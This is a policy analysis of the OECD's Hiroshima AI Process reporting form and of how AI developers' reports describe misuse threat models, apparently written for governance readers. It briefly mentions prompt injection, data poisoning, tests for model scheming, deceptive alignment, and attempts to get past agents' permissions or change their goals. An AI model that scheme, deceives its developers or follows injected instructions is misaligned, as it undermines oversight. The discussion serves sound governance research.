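The OECD's 2025 analysis came out before the last five of the 25 reports, so it can't have covered them all, although the OECD has since written that it did.

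### What changed in version 2.0

The OECD tested the second version of the form with organisations from seven countries before launching it in May 2026. It made the form more structured to help more small and medium-sized firms take part. The *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has 31 numbered questions, many with several parts, and often combines tick boxes with space for an explanation.

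Respondents first say whether they are model developers, application developers (who build products on models) or deployers (who put those products to use). Symbols beside each question show which roles it is for. Nearly all the questions are recommended for more than one role, and only the question about sources of training data is marked for model developers alone. OpenAI and the Paris transport operator RATP, for example, get the same question about how they classify risks.

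That first question covers misuse more fully than its predecessor. One box is for organisations that set "dangerous capability thresholds" and require safeguards once a model reaches them. The OECD gives CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous autonomy as examples, so the form now includes two of the Code's clearest misuse risks.

The drawback is that one box covers them all. A company with a threshold for biological weapons but none for cyberattacks would tick it, and so would a company with the reverse. The tick also doesn't show whether a company ran months of trials with volunteers or wrote one sentence in a policy.

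In Question 1A, which is better, the OECD asks how an organisation defines the thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated", may count as "unreasonable". The wording is close to Commitment II of the Seoul Commitments, which a footnote cites, and it ties the Code's undefined term to the Seoul idea of thresholds set in advance.

Organisations may add specific examples of situations where their systems could pose "unreasonable or intolerable risk", but they don't have to. In Seoul, companies promised to give such examples. An organisation without formal thresholds can instead describe how it makes decisions about severe risks. This is reasonable for a transport operator, but a frontier developer that would rather not state a numerical threshold can also use this option.

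The OECD now also asks, in question 2.A, who has the authority to deploy a system, what evidence and criteria they need, who must approve, and which safeguards must be in place. Neither the Code nor the Seoul Commitments ask for this much detail. A specific answer would give outsiders good evidence of whether a bad test result could affect deployment.

Set against the yardstick, the two versions compare as follows.

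| Question | Version 1 (2025) | Version 2.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the attacker? | Not asked | Not asked |
| What help does the model give, beyond what is available elsewhere? | Not asked | A box for capability thresholds; no point of comparison |
| What steps lead to the harm? | Not asked | A box for techniques such as "bottleneck assessments"; no request to describe the steps |
| How large is the harm, and how likely? | Whether the organisation uses risk metrics | Thresholds, which organisations may base on impact, reversibility and scale |
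| Which test result would change a decision? | How testing informs release and safeguards; no result requested | Thresholds, and the evidence and criteria for release |

The term "threat modeling" appears in version 2.0, in a box under question 11. The examples given there are data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from), prompt injection (hiding instructions in text the model will read) and the security of AI agents. All three are mainly about defending the AI system from attack, so an organisation could tick the box after studying how criminals might tamper with its model, without considering how they might use it to attack a hospital, for example.

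Question 4e of version 1 covered sharing information about misuse. The nearest equivalent in the new form, question 3, covers reports of "risks, incidents or vulnerabilities" and no longer names misuse, though organisations can still mention it when they describe what they share.

The other main addition concerns AI agents, which are systems that can plan and act with some independence and use tools such as a web browser. The OECD asks whether an organisation builds or deploys agents and what controls it applies, such as limiting the tools an agent may use or letting a person interrupt it. These questions are mostly about keeping agents under control, though the same limits could hinder a criminal who tried to use an agent to attack someone else's network.

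Tick boxes also make answers easier to count. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the first 31 organisations to use version 2.0 build or deploy agents, and that 20 of those 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks. With free text alone, an analyst could not have told whether the other six had no such practices or had just not mentioned them. The threshold box allows a similar count for dangerous capabilities, although a tick does not show that the work was done well.

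Companies that already comply with European rules can reuse some of their paperwork. The French organisation CeSIA compared version 2.0 of the form with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models, and published the results in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*. It found that the European rules cover the subjects of 80 per cent of the questions, and that 58 per cent of those questions, or a little under half of the whole form, align strongly or partially with the rules.

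### Who has pledged, and who has filed

The OECD (2026) named more than 50 organisations that pledged in May to complete the new form. Fewer than half of them had a report on the OECD's list by the end of November. The list had 35 reports for 2026, 31 dated 2 October and four from November, and many came from organisations that were not among those that pledged.

| Developer | Pledged by the May 2026 launch | Report for 2025 | Report for 2026, by end of November |
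|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cohere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | Apparently | Apparently | Apparently |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic submitted a report although it had not pledged to. Mistral AI, which did pledge, has yet to report and is also one of the Seoul signatories without a safety framework, so it has published neither of the two documents where a reader might look for its threat models. Meta, Nvidia and xAI have safety frameworks but have neither submitted a report nor pledged to. The lack of reports from Meta and xAI is a particular loss because their frameworks describe in more detail than most how an attack might unfold.

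The OECD originally said that its next analytical review would use reports received by 1 September 2026. That review had not appeared by 1 December. By then, OECD staff had published two short articles on the first 31 reports, and the OECD had invited organisations to submit reports by 15 January 2027 for a future analysis.

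## What do developers' Hiroshima reports say about misuse?

The reports filed on the first version of the form differ greatly in length. Bogen and colleagues give page counts for 24 of them, ranging from 9 pages for Data Privacy and AI, a very small German firm, to 60 for Microsoft. Half have 17 pages or fewer. OpenAI filed 30 pages, Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea filed 14, and Anthropic filed 10. The counts include the OECD's printed questions, which fill much of the shortest reports.

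The companies discuss finding misuse mostly in section 1 of the form. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft name weapons or cyberattacks there, and Amazon names both slightly later. All four describe their testing at some length, but neither they nor Anthropic describes a particular kind of attacker in any detail, how an attack would unfold, or a test result that would hold back a release.

### OpenAI's categories and levels

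In its Hiroshima report, OpenAI begins its answer on how it classifies risks (question 1a) with its Preparedness Framework. A model with a "High" capability needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before OpenAI can release it, and a model with a "Critical" capability needs them before OpenAI can develop it further. OpenAI doesn't say there what a model has to be able to do to reach each level. The framework itself does explain this, and for biology it refers to help for a novice. Section 1 of the report doesn't mention novices, so someone who read only the report would not learn whose abilities OpenAI is worried about.

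OpenAI also describes how it manages risk more broadly across the company. It sorts risks into types, such as compliance, security, reputational and operational, and rates each risk by its likelihood and its impact on users, the public and OpenAI. It then compares the ratings with "defined risk thresholds" to decide whether a risk is acceptable, needs mitigation or is unacceptable.

OpenAI's Hiroshima report mentions likelihood, which its published capability thresholds don't include. If the company estimates how likely a biological attack is and compares the estimate with a limit, it is doing more than its framework discloses. But the types of risk in the report suggest a method designed for ordinary corporate problems, such as a lawsuit or a service failure. OpenAI gives no threshold value or worked example. It also doesn't explain how the two systems relate, for instance whether a model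 below High could still pose an "unacceptable" risk of misuse.

OpenAI's report then lists eight areas of concern, with about a line on each. It puts the "ability to assist with cyber or chemical and biological attacks" under public safety and national security. Other entries cover privacy, bias, how well users understand a system, and misuse by businesses that build on OpenAI's models. The list shows that OpenAI has considered weapons, but it explains them no further than the other concerns.

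OpenAI is more concrete about testing. Before it launched GPT-4o, more than 100 outside testers from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages in total, tried to make the model misbehave. Over several months, they had access to versions at different stages of training. Long access matters because a criminal who wants code for breaking into a hospital network will keep trying for more than a few hours. The range of languages is also important because a model that refuses a request in English may grant it in another language. However, OpenAI doesn't specify how many of the testers worked on cyberattacks or biology, what they attempted, or how often they succeeded. For details, it refers readers to the system card, a document that a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards.

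The company also names outside organisations that have assessed its models, including the American and British AI safety institutes, METR and Apollo Research. Its two examples are both tests of its o1 model. Apollo tested for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, and METR tested how well the model could work autonomously and do AI research. Neither test was about a person using the model to cause harm.

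OpenAI describes misuse most specifically in its answer to question 1h, about working with others on systemic risks. It has disrupted covert influence operations that tried to use its models for deception. It bans chatbots that impersonate candidates and trains ChatGPT to refuse requests for targeted political persuasion. To find images of child sexual abuse, it compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known images and runs a separate program to detect new ones.

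This part of OpenAI's report at least shows who the wrongdoers are and how the company tries to stop them. OpenAI has already encountered these harms on its own service, so it has evidence to draw on. It has no such record for biological weapons, so it refers to its research on measuring the risk and links to a study on an early-warning system.

The metrics OpenAI lists are the frequency of flagged outputs, scores for output quality, differences in performance between demographic groups, and expert judgement. None of them measures uplift. One of its caveats does bear on misuse: an acceptable risk in one product may be a high risk in another. For example, a model that can explain a software flaw is more useful to an extortion gang once it can also run code and browse the web, and a single score for the model would not reflect that difference.

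### Anthropic's directions to another page

Anthropic (2025) answered question 1a in one sentence: "Please see the 'Risk Identification' section of our Transparency Hub". The hub is a part of the company's website that describes its safety practices. Anthropic gave the same kind of answer to every other descriptive question in section 1. In 36 of its 39 answers on the form, it referred the reader to the hub, in a few cases adding a sentence or two of explanation.

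The three exceptions contain little about misuse. Anthropic ticked "yes" when asked whether it uses incident reports to identify risks. It wrote that all staff receive security and privacy training every year and learn about its Responsible Scaling Policy when they join. It also described how it lets users know they are talking to an AI system. The word "misuse" occurs only in the OECD's questions. The report's own text contains no misuse threat, attacker, test result or threshold.

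Some useful evidence is available outside Anthropic's Hiroshima report. In its answer to question 3a, the company says its public documents include the details and results of its safety evaluations and red-teaming, and it refers to the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's trials of how much this model helped novices directly address the yardstick's question about extra help, but a reader of the report would have to know to look for them.

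The hub page, Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, lists both the Hiroshima Code and the Seoul Commitments as "related commitments" under the company's safety policies. In a PDF copy of the hub, Anthropic says it will add security and deployment safeguards when models reach certain capability thresholds. The company uses this same policy to answer for both international texts, but it did not include the information about thresholds in the OECD's form.

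A company has good reasons to answer like this. Anthropic had already published the information, and a second version would need separate updating. Copying text between documents also causes mistakes. In the reports the OECD published, Amazon's answer about testing includes the sentence "In this service card, we provide an overview of our methodology", which evidently came from one of its product documents, and Microsoft's report opens with the same paragraph twice.

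Most of the links in Anthropic's PDF lead to the same long web page, where the reader has to find the right section. Someone comparing how 25 organisations answered question 1b would find nothing to compare in Anthropic's answer. Amazon's approach is better because, although it also refers readers to its safety framework repeatedly, it usually gives a few sentences of its own first.

A more serious problem is that Anthropic can change the answer without filing a new report. The hub page now describes a framework for complying with California's SB 53, which the state's governor signed in September 2025, five months after Anthropic filed its report. Anyone who follows the link today reads a later answer than the one Anthropic gave the OECD. That helps a reader who wants to know the company's present policy, but nobody can use the page to check whether Anthropic did what it had said it was doing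 unless somebody kept a copy of the old version. The OECD's rule on conduct that doesn't match a report is also harder to apply when the report's contents are on a separate page that has changed.

### The threats and attackers that Microsoft, Google and Amazon name

Microsoft gives the clearest account of the misuse it is looking for. In its answer to question 1a, it names three capabilities that it tracks in its most powerful models, two of which concern misuse. One is the ability to give "significant capability uplift to an actor" who wants to develop and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The other is the ability to give the same uplift to somebody planning highly disruptive or destructive cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.

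Of the five companies' answers to question 1a, this comes closest to a threat model. It includes an aim, a kind of help and two stages of an attack, but the "actor" could be anyone from a teenager to an intelligence agency. Microsoft's own framework distinguishes a moderately skilled person from an expert. Adding that distinction to the 60-page report would have taken one line and would not have helped anyone build a weapon.

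Google writes that its Frontier Safety Framework has two sets of "critical capability levels" (CCLs), one for misuse and one for deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to follow its developers' wishes while pursuing different aims. Google describes the first set as "misuse CCLs that can indicate heightened risk of severe harm from misuse", but does not specify which kinds of misuse they cover.

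Google is more specific two questions later, where it lists risks it tests its frontier models for: self-proliferation, offensive cybersecurity, harm to children, and persuasion. Neither this list nor the rest of section 1 mentions biological or chemical weapons, although Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for them. A reader who took the Hiroshima report as a full account would wrongly conclude that Google wasn't looking for one of the gravest risks in the Code.

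Amazon's report covers its Nova family of models. Its answer to question 1a refers to "Critical Capability Thresholds across key risk categories" but doesn't name the categories. Its answer to question 2h, on how the company deals with vulnerabilities and incidents, lists them as CBRN, offensive cyber operations, and AI that automates AI research. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework* defines these thresholds as capabilities that could cause significant harm to the public "if misused". In it, Amazon also promises not to release a model that reaches a threshold unless appropriate safeguards are in place.

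Google and Amazon also write about protecting their own systems and customers from attackers. Google has an "AI Red Team" that uses intelligence about real hackers to simulate people "who might target AI systems". Amazon has a team that tracks the methods of dozens of advanced hostile groups and sometimes helps to take down their infrastructure. In these passages, neither company describes looking for people who would use a model as a tool.

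A group that breaks into hospital networks is a likely user of a model that writes good attack code, and a cloud company that has watched the group for years knows which steps it finds hard. That knowledge would be an excellent starting point for a misuse threat model. Amazon writes that it is committed to working with governments, experts and other companies to keep its thresholds in line with emerging threats, but it doesn't explain whether it uses what its security team learns about hostile groups when setting those thresholds.

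Microsoft lists "threat modeling" among its ways to identify risks but gives no example of what the modeling produces. The term may refer mainly to attacks on the AI system itself, as in version 2.0 of the OECD's form.

### What kinds of testing the companies describe

Microsoft describes its automated testing in more detail than the other companies. One AI model plays a hostile user in conversations with the system under test. Another acts as a judge and marks each conversation using instructions written by human experts. Microsoft compares the judge's marks with human marks and adjusts the instructions where the two differ. It then uses the marked conversations to calculate how often the system produces harmful content.

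In 2024 Microsoft extended the tests to information about elections and to protected material such as song lyrics, news, recipes and computer code. It also tests for sexual, violent and hateful content and for content about self-harm. In principle, the hostile model could also pose as an extortionist who wants help with a hospital break-in, but Microsoft gives no example of this kind. A judge can recognize a hateful message or a copied lyric by reading it, but it can't tell from a reply alone how much the reply would help an attacker, because that depends on what the attacker already knows and does next.

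Microsoft writes that qualified outside experts take part in its evaluations of weapons and cyberattack risks "as appropriate", but it describes no particular evaluation in these areas. It also warns that the science of testing in general is young, that many widely used benchmarks translate poorly to real settings, and that benchmarks are not improving as fast as the models.

Google describes "early warning evaluations" with an "alert threshold", which it sets so that it should notice an approaching danger before its next round of tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a score of 60 on a hacking test marks the dangerous level and that scores rise by no more than 10 points between rounds. Google could set the alert at 50, because a model that scored 49 would stay below 60 until the next round. If progress sped up to 20 points a round, Google would have to lower the alert to 40 or test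 more often, and it says it may do either.

In these tests Google also tries to equip a model with "scaffolding", software that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. This is sensible because criminals would add such software themselves. The arrangement fits the Seoul promise to monitor how close a model is to a threshold, but Google doesn't give the score that would set off an alert, the interval between tests or any results.

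Google also gives unusual detail about its outside testers. For its Gemini 1.5 model, outside groups that included subject experts and a government body designed their own testing methods. Some worked full-time and others one or two days a week. This is better evidence of independence than the Code asks for. But Google writes only that each group tested "a particular domain area", so the reader can't tell whether any looked at weapons.

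Amazon is the only one of the five to list uplift studies among its tests in answer to question 1c. It also says which risks some of its testers assessed. For its Nova Premier model, the firm Nemesys Insights assessed CBRN risks and METR assessed automated AI research. Amazon names no outside tester for cyberattacks. It links to *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, in which its own staff (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues) combined benchmarks, expert red-teaming and uplift studies to determine whether the model exceeded the company's thresholds for release.

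A reader who follows Amazon's links can trace a named risk to a named tester, a particular model and a decision about its release. None of the other reports makes misuse risks as easy to trace. Amazon had the advantage of filing in October 2025, six months after the others. But Amazon's Hiroshima report is mostly a guide to the documents it links to, and it contains no results from the CBRN or cyber tests.

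### How other companies read the same questions

Salesforce sells software that businesses use to manage sales and customers, and its AI products use both its own models and its partners'. In its 34-page report, Salesforce describes risk mainly in terms of what its business customers might do with its tools and how those tools might treat people. Its product teams go through a review that sorts possible harms into types, and they record the risk of each before and after safeguards.

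Salesforce addresses severe misuse by forbidding it. Its customer policy bans "Weapons development", along with child sexual exploitation, political manipulation, individual legal or medical advice, and dating apps. The policy also says the tools are not intended for warfare, for running critical infrastructure or for other uses that could kill people. With a ban, honest customers know what is prohibited, and Salesforce has grounds to cut off the others. But the ban doesn't show whether the tools could help anyone develop a weapon, and Salesforce reports no test of that.

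The tests Salesforce reports are for bias, toxic language, privacy and robustness. When a model scores low on a test, the company looks more closely. If a model does badly on toxicity, for instance, people try to provoke toxic replies to find out what kind it produces. Salesforce also uses "fuzzing", in which software generates many random variations on attacks that have already worked for human testers and records which ones succeed.

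Another set of tests, called "ExploitAI", covers attacks on AI agents. Testers try to get past an agent's permissions, change its goals or corrupt the information it relies on. Salesforce may be right to concentrate on this kind of misuse, because a criminal is unlikely to ask a sales assistant how to make a nerve agent but might well trick one into handing over a hospital's contact records. The report barely discusses weapons, but it may still be a sound account of how Salesforce's products are most likely to be misused.

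The reports don't use the word "misuse" consistently. Salesforce uses "malicious use" for deliberate attempts to cause harm and "benign misuse" for undesirable output when people use a product as expected, which is close to what this reference calls an accident. Counting mentions of "misuse" across the reports would therefore combine different kinds of problems.

The nine Japanese companies in the list by Bogen and colleagues each filed a report of 10 to 18 pages. The report from NTT (2025), the telecommunications group, has 12 pages. NTT answered question 1a in two sentences, saying it uses a common checklist and sorts risks into three levels: "unacceptable (prohibited), high, and limited". It gave no example of a risk for any level.

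NTT classifies a system's risk by its intended use. This works well for accidents, since a tool that screens patients needs more care than one that drafts emails, but less well for misuse, because attackers ignore the intended use. The email tool would probably count as limited risk, yet an extortionist could use it to trick a nurse into revealing a password. A checklist of intended uses would need a separate question about who else might want the tool.

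Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI developer that filed a 13-page Hiroshima report, includes misuse in its internal rules. In slides from July 2025 that link to the report, Preferred Networks (2025) lists twelve subjects for its AI governance, two of which are misuse of specialist knowledge and misuse for crime. It is unclear from the slides whether specialist knowledge means knowledge that a model gives its users, which would be close to the idea of uplift, or the expertise of the company's own staff.

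The company also has each project record in writing whether it can address the items in the company's guidelines, and the reasons for its choices. This is a useful addition to a checklist because managers can question the reasons. The chief executive chairs the committee that oversees AI risk, so an objection could reach someone who can act on it. The slides don't identify any particular criminal or crime.

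### The reports against the yardstick

The table applies the yardstick to section 1 of six reports. It also includes the section 2 answers where Amazon names its risk areas and Salesforce explains how it scores risks. It leaves out the documents the companies link to.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | Salesforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which severe misuse does it name? | "Cyber or chemical and biological attacks" | None | "Offensive cybersecurity", persuasion, harm to children | CBRN weapons; "destructive cyberattacks" | CBRN; "Offensive Cyber Operations" | "Weapons development", as a banned use |
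| Who is the attacker? | Covert influence operators; nobody for weapons or cyberattacks | Not described | Only people who attack AI systems | "An actor" who wants a weapon or a cyberattack; no skills or resources | Only groups that its security team tracks | Customers who break the rules; people who trick its agents |
| What help does the model give, beyond what is available elsewhere? | "Ability to assist"; no comparison | Not described | Not described | "Significant capability uplift"; no comparison | Uplift studies; no results | Not described |
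| What steps lead to the harm? | Not described | Not described | Not described | Developing and deploying a weapon | Not described | Ways to manipulate an agent; no later steps |
| How large is the harm, and how likely? | Rates both; no figures | Not described | "Severe harm"; no figures | "Highly disruptive"; no figures | No figures | Scores severity and frequency; no figures for misuse |
| Which test result would change a decision? | High and Critical levels; no result given | Not described | An "alert threshold"; no value given | High or critical risk leads to further review; no result given | Reaching a threshold requires safeguards; no result given | A low score leads to more testing; no value given |

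The large developers' reports are strongest in the bottom row. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all mention a level or threshold and what follows from it. Microsoft goes furthest, promising to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently mitigate. An outsider still couldn't use any of the four reports to predict a decision about a particular model, because none contains the measurement that would show whether the model is above or below the threshold.

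The row on steps has the fewest entries, most likely because the OECD didn't ask for them. Microsoft's two stages come from its definition of the risk, and Salesforce's from its account of security testing.

Except for Anthropic's, all six reports contain some numbers in section 1. The next table sets out the main ones.

| Company | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | More than 100 outside testers for one model | Effort spent on testing |
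| Google | More than 24,000 prompts in a benchmark by an industry group it helped found; an initial $10 million for a joint research fund | Size of a test; money for research |
| Microsoft | Over 2,000 stars from users of the code-sharing site GitHub for its red-teaming software, and more than 200 copies | Popularity of a tool |
| Amazon | "Millions of threats each day" detected and mitigated | Activity of its security systems |
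| Salesforce | 19 internal and 2 external red-teaming exercises; biased output cut from 69 to 4 per cent in work with one partner | Effort, and the result of a safeguard |

Salesforce's drop from 69 to 4 per cent, which concerns bias, is the only figure here that shows what testing found and what changed as a result. None of the large developers gives an equivalent for misuse, such as how often testers with basic programming skills broke into a simulated hospital network with a model's help. Such a figure would not reveal how the testers did it. Salesforce also rightly warns that its own numbers have limits. A toxicity score doesn't show how severe the toxic replies are, and a model may score well because its developer trained it on the test questions.

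### Who reported again in 2026

Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported on the first version of the form had filed again by the end of November 2026, according to the OECD list. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Salesforce, NEC, Fujitsu and NTT. An American organisation listed without a name in both years appears to be Google, because its earlier entry has the same date as Google's first report.

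All sixteen second reports have the same publication date, 2 October 2026, although some are for the second quarter and others for the third. The OECD probably published them together after its deadline of 1 September. The public waited months for at least some companies' updates.

A company's second report may differ from its first only because the form changed. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft already described capability thresholds in 2025, so if any of them ticked the box for such thresholds in version 2.0 of the form, that would add nothing. If Anthropic ticked it, it would disclose more than it did in its first report, but its policy already contained thresholds then. Examples of intolerable risk, which the form requests but doesn't require, would be much more informative, because none of these companies gave an attack scenario in section 1 of its first report.

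The OECD invites organisations to update their reports once a year, but developers release models more often. In April 2025, OpenAI illustrated its red-teaming with GPT-4o, launched eleven months earlier, and Google's example of outside testing was Gemini 1.5, an even older model. Amazon's only report refers to an evaluation of Nova Premier. That report was on the OECD's list in November 2026, but the listing gave no information about how Amazon had tested any model since.

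## Does a thin report mean thin threat modelling?

In their first Hiroshima reports, the large AI developers barely described who might misuse their models, and none said what test result would make them hold back a release. They may not have worked these things out, or they may have done so and left them out of the reports. Three groups of researchers have studied the first round of reports. Their findings help explain why the reports are thin, though none of the groups set out to measure threat modelling.

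### What researchers found in the first round

The OECD's own paper, which Perset and Fialho Esposito published in September 2025, covers 20 reports and describes what the organisations wrote about themselves. The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* gives the paper's main findings. Some organisations assessed risks to society as a whole, while others looked only at particular applications. Many used red-teaming or used AI tools to test other AI systems, and the developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards.

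Larger technology firms tended to concentrate on systemic risks and had more advanced evaluation methods. *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier OECD post on the first 19 reports, gives "large-scale misuse" as an example of what larger companies look for. Smaller organisations focused more on problems specific to their sector.

The OECD also found that organisations combine quantitative metrics with expert judgement. The guide for organisations new to reporting from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), gives examples of such metrics: bias scores, false-alarm rates, counts of vulnerabilities, and measures of how far a system's inputs have drifted from its training data. None of these metrics captures uplift, so a company can use many of them without knowing how much its model would help an attacker.

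In its press release on the paper, the OECD (2025) said that leading developers were taking "significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. That may be true, but the OECD relied on the companies' own descriptions, which it had not verified. The amount of detail in such a report is weak evidence of whether a developer's practice is good or bad.

In *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), researchers in Tokyo, describe asking 11 of the first 19 participating organisations why they had taken part. Seven were Japanese and four were American (Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce). The researchers could not interview the other eight, which included Anthropic. Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes, mostly with the people who had drafted the company's answers, who spoke anonymously and on their own behalf. The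 sample questions concern disclosure, verification and incentives, so the interviews are better evidence of why companies reported than of how they look for threats.

The companies wrote for five audiences. Some wanted international bodies such as the OECD to see them as leaders in responsible AI. Others hoped to win regulators' trust and influence future rules, to give business customers the information they need for contracts, or to improve their reputation with the public. Many also valued the process for bringing their own staff together. A specialist who wants to check a biological threat model does not fit easily into any of these audiences. A company writing for buyers of office software, for example, has little reason to discuss biological threats.

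On 3 June 2025 the researchers presented evaluation criteria and a sample ranking to a meeting of companies, officials and academics in Tokyo. Some participants objected strongly. Ema and colleagues concluded that simple rankings would discourage companies from reporting, and would lead those that did report to pursue a better score at the expense of openness. Ema Lab, University of Tokyo (2025) noted in project slides that many companies opposed any scoring that ignored differences between business models. That objection is fair when a ranking compares a preparatory school with Microsoft, but much weaker when it compares a handful of frontier developers, whose models could all help the same would-be poisoner.

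The broadest of the three studies came from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology in January 2026. Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports, collected 110 survey responses and interviewed civil society representatives, practitioners at major AI companies and people who had designed the form. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and about half of the respondents had heard of the form but didn't know it in detail. The survey is therefore weak evidence of the reports' quality, and the researchers' own reading matters more here.

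They found that most answers, even the relatively detailed ones, were high-level and hard to verify. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. The organisations described red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. Thirteen of the 24 organisations wrote about company-wide practices, another ten combined these with details of particular models, and only one focused on a model. Writing about company-wide practices makes uplift hard to report, because uplift depends on what a particular model can do.

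Bogen and colleagues also observed that companies under intense public scrutiny could say more but "may paradoxically provide less granular information". Some relied on policies and system cards they had published elsewhere. Many smaller developers described their risk assessment and testing in detail but wrote little about governance.

The OECD's finding that larger firms have more advanced methods can still be right, because the OECD was describing what companies do, while Bogen and colleagues were describing how much of it they put on the form. If both are right, the amount of detail in a report is a poor guide to the work behind it. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the study's authors had joined Amazon's cloud business by the time it appeared, but its findings are hardly favourable to large developers.

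### One threat in three Anthropic documents

Anthropic is a useful case because it filed one of the shortest reports but has published a safety framework and test results. The table compares what three sources show about biological misuse. The policy column uses version 2.2, which Anthropic has since replaced. The last column covers the Claude 3.7 Sonnet tests that METR described.

| Question | Hiroshima report, April 2025 | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 2.2 | Tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
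|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the attacker? | Not described | People with a basic technical background; at a higher level, state weapons programmes | Novices |
| What help does the model give, beyond what is available elsewhere? | Not described | "Significant" help; no point of comparison | Trials of how much the model helped novices |
| What steps lead to the harm? | Not described | Creating or obtaining a weapon, then deploying it | Acquiring a pathogen, parts of which the model might automate |
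| How large is the harm, and how likely? | Not described | "Catastrophic"; no figures | Outside the scope of the tests |
| Which test result would change a decision? | Not described | No result given; reaching the threshold requires stronger safeguards | Results to judge against the threshold |

It would have been a mistake to infer from the thin Hiroshima report that Anthropic's threat modelling was thin. Someone who read only that report would not learn that Anthropic's policy covers biological weapons, what kind of attacker the company has in mind, or that it had already tested how much a model helps novices.

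However, the other documents don't show that the modelling was deep. The policy has no estimate of likelihood and no test score that would stop a release, and it covers the route to an attack in a few words. Anthropic may have a fuller private analysis, but the public documents show only that it had thought about the attacker and measured some of the help a model could give them.

Google's report could mislead readers more seriously, because its list of tested risks can look complete even though it omits biological weapons. Readers who are given a link at least know to look elsewhere.

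A long report doesn't show that a company's threat modelling is thorough either. Microsoft filed the longest of the 24 reports, but its safety framework tied for the lowest risk identification score in the study by Stelling and colleagues. One company isn't enough to establish a pattern, and the scores rate documents rather than the work companies do privately.

### Six reasons why a report might be thin

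Several of the explanations in this table could apply to the same company.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Where it is most plausible |
|---|---|---|
| The questions invite general answers | The same company gives details when somebody asks a narrower question | Every kind of organisation |
| The details are in other documents | The linked document contained them on the day the company filed | Large developers with safety frameworks and system cards |
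| Details could help attackers | The company shows the details to vetted experts, and publishes harmless facts freely | Frontier developers, on biology and cyberattacks |
| Details are commercially sensitive | Customers receive them under contract | Firms that sell to other businesses; close competitors |
| Too few staff | Answers are short on every subject and improve when the firm gets help | Small firms |
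| There is no threat model | An auditor, regulator or former employee looks for one and finds nothing | Firms that build on other companies' models; developers with no published framework |

The evidence is strongest for the form's questions as an explanation for thin reports. Many of them ask whether an organisation does something, but not what it does. Bogen and colleagues found that companies typically replied that they had privacy policies and practices but wrote little about what these involved, and wrote even less specifically when asked about accountability and risk. The people Ema and colleagues interviewed often couldn't tell what a question was for or how much detail to give. But the form didn't prevent anyone from writing more. Microsoft answered the same question about classifying risks as other companies, and described the help its models might give to someone building a weapon.

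Much of what is missing from the large developers' reports is on pages they link to. About a third of the 24 reports use links extensively, some to add detail and others in place of an answer. This explanation for thin reports is the easiest to check, because a reader can follow the links. It largely holds for what Anthropic's report leaves out about biological weapons, but not for a company whose linked pages are as general as its report.

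A report may also be thin because of how the company drafted it. *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook (Version 1.0)* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) includes short accounts by companies that have reported. The Japanese telecoms company KDDI gave the OECD's questions to a generative AI model, which drafted answers from public sources within seconds, and staff then checked them by hand. Microsoft drew on its Frontier Governance Framework and other existing documents. Both methods are efficient, and KDDI's also avoids leaking secrets. But a report based only on published material can't include a threat model that the company has never published.

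The fear of helping attackers is a good reason to leave out the difficult steps in making a weapon, and the OECD tells organisations to omit sensitive information. But that fear does not explain why a report would not describe the attacker at all, since Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all state the attacker's level of education in their published safety frameworks. Neither Ema and colleagues nor Bogen and colleagues list this fear among the concerns that companies raised with them.

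Commercial secrecy is a better-supported explanation. The OECD found that firms selling to other businesses disclose information mainly through contracts, and Bogen and colleagues found that heavy use of links was associated with competitive sensitivity as well as size. They add that companies may resist closer comparison if it would expose gaps in their practices. Still, customers mostly want to know how a supplier protects their data, so their contracts may not contain a biological threat model either, and a rival would gain little from learning that a company's threat model includes biology graduates.

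A shortage of staff may explain only some of the thin reports. Eighteen of the 24 organisations had at least 250 employees, and only three had fewer than ten. The smaller developers often gave detailed answers on risk assessment, although this explanation predicts thin ones. Even a large company may leave the reporting to one busy person, though. In slides on the interviews, the University of Tokyo (2025) recorded that companies, especially Japanese ones, struggled to get internal approval, and that the deadline fell around the end of the Japanese financial year.

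The last possibility is that the company has no threat model. Bogen and colleagues found that telecoms operators and IT services firms had added AI to their existing risk management and engaged little with problems such as the risks of frontier models. That is reasonable for many of these firms. A company that builds a customer service tool on OpenAI's model can leave the biological threat model to OpenAI, though it should still consider how a fraudster might use the tool.

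A missing threat model would be a serious failing for a frontier developer, but none of the three studies could have detected one. They relied on published reports, interviews and a survey, so a company that had done no threat modelling could look the same as one that had kept its work private. Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. This suggests that such gaps are common, but it doesn't identify the companies that have them.

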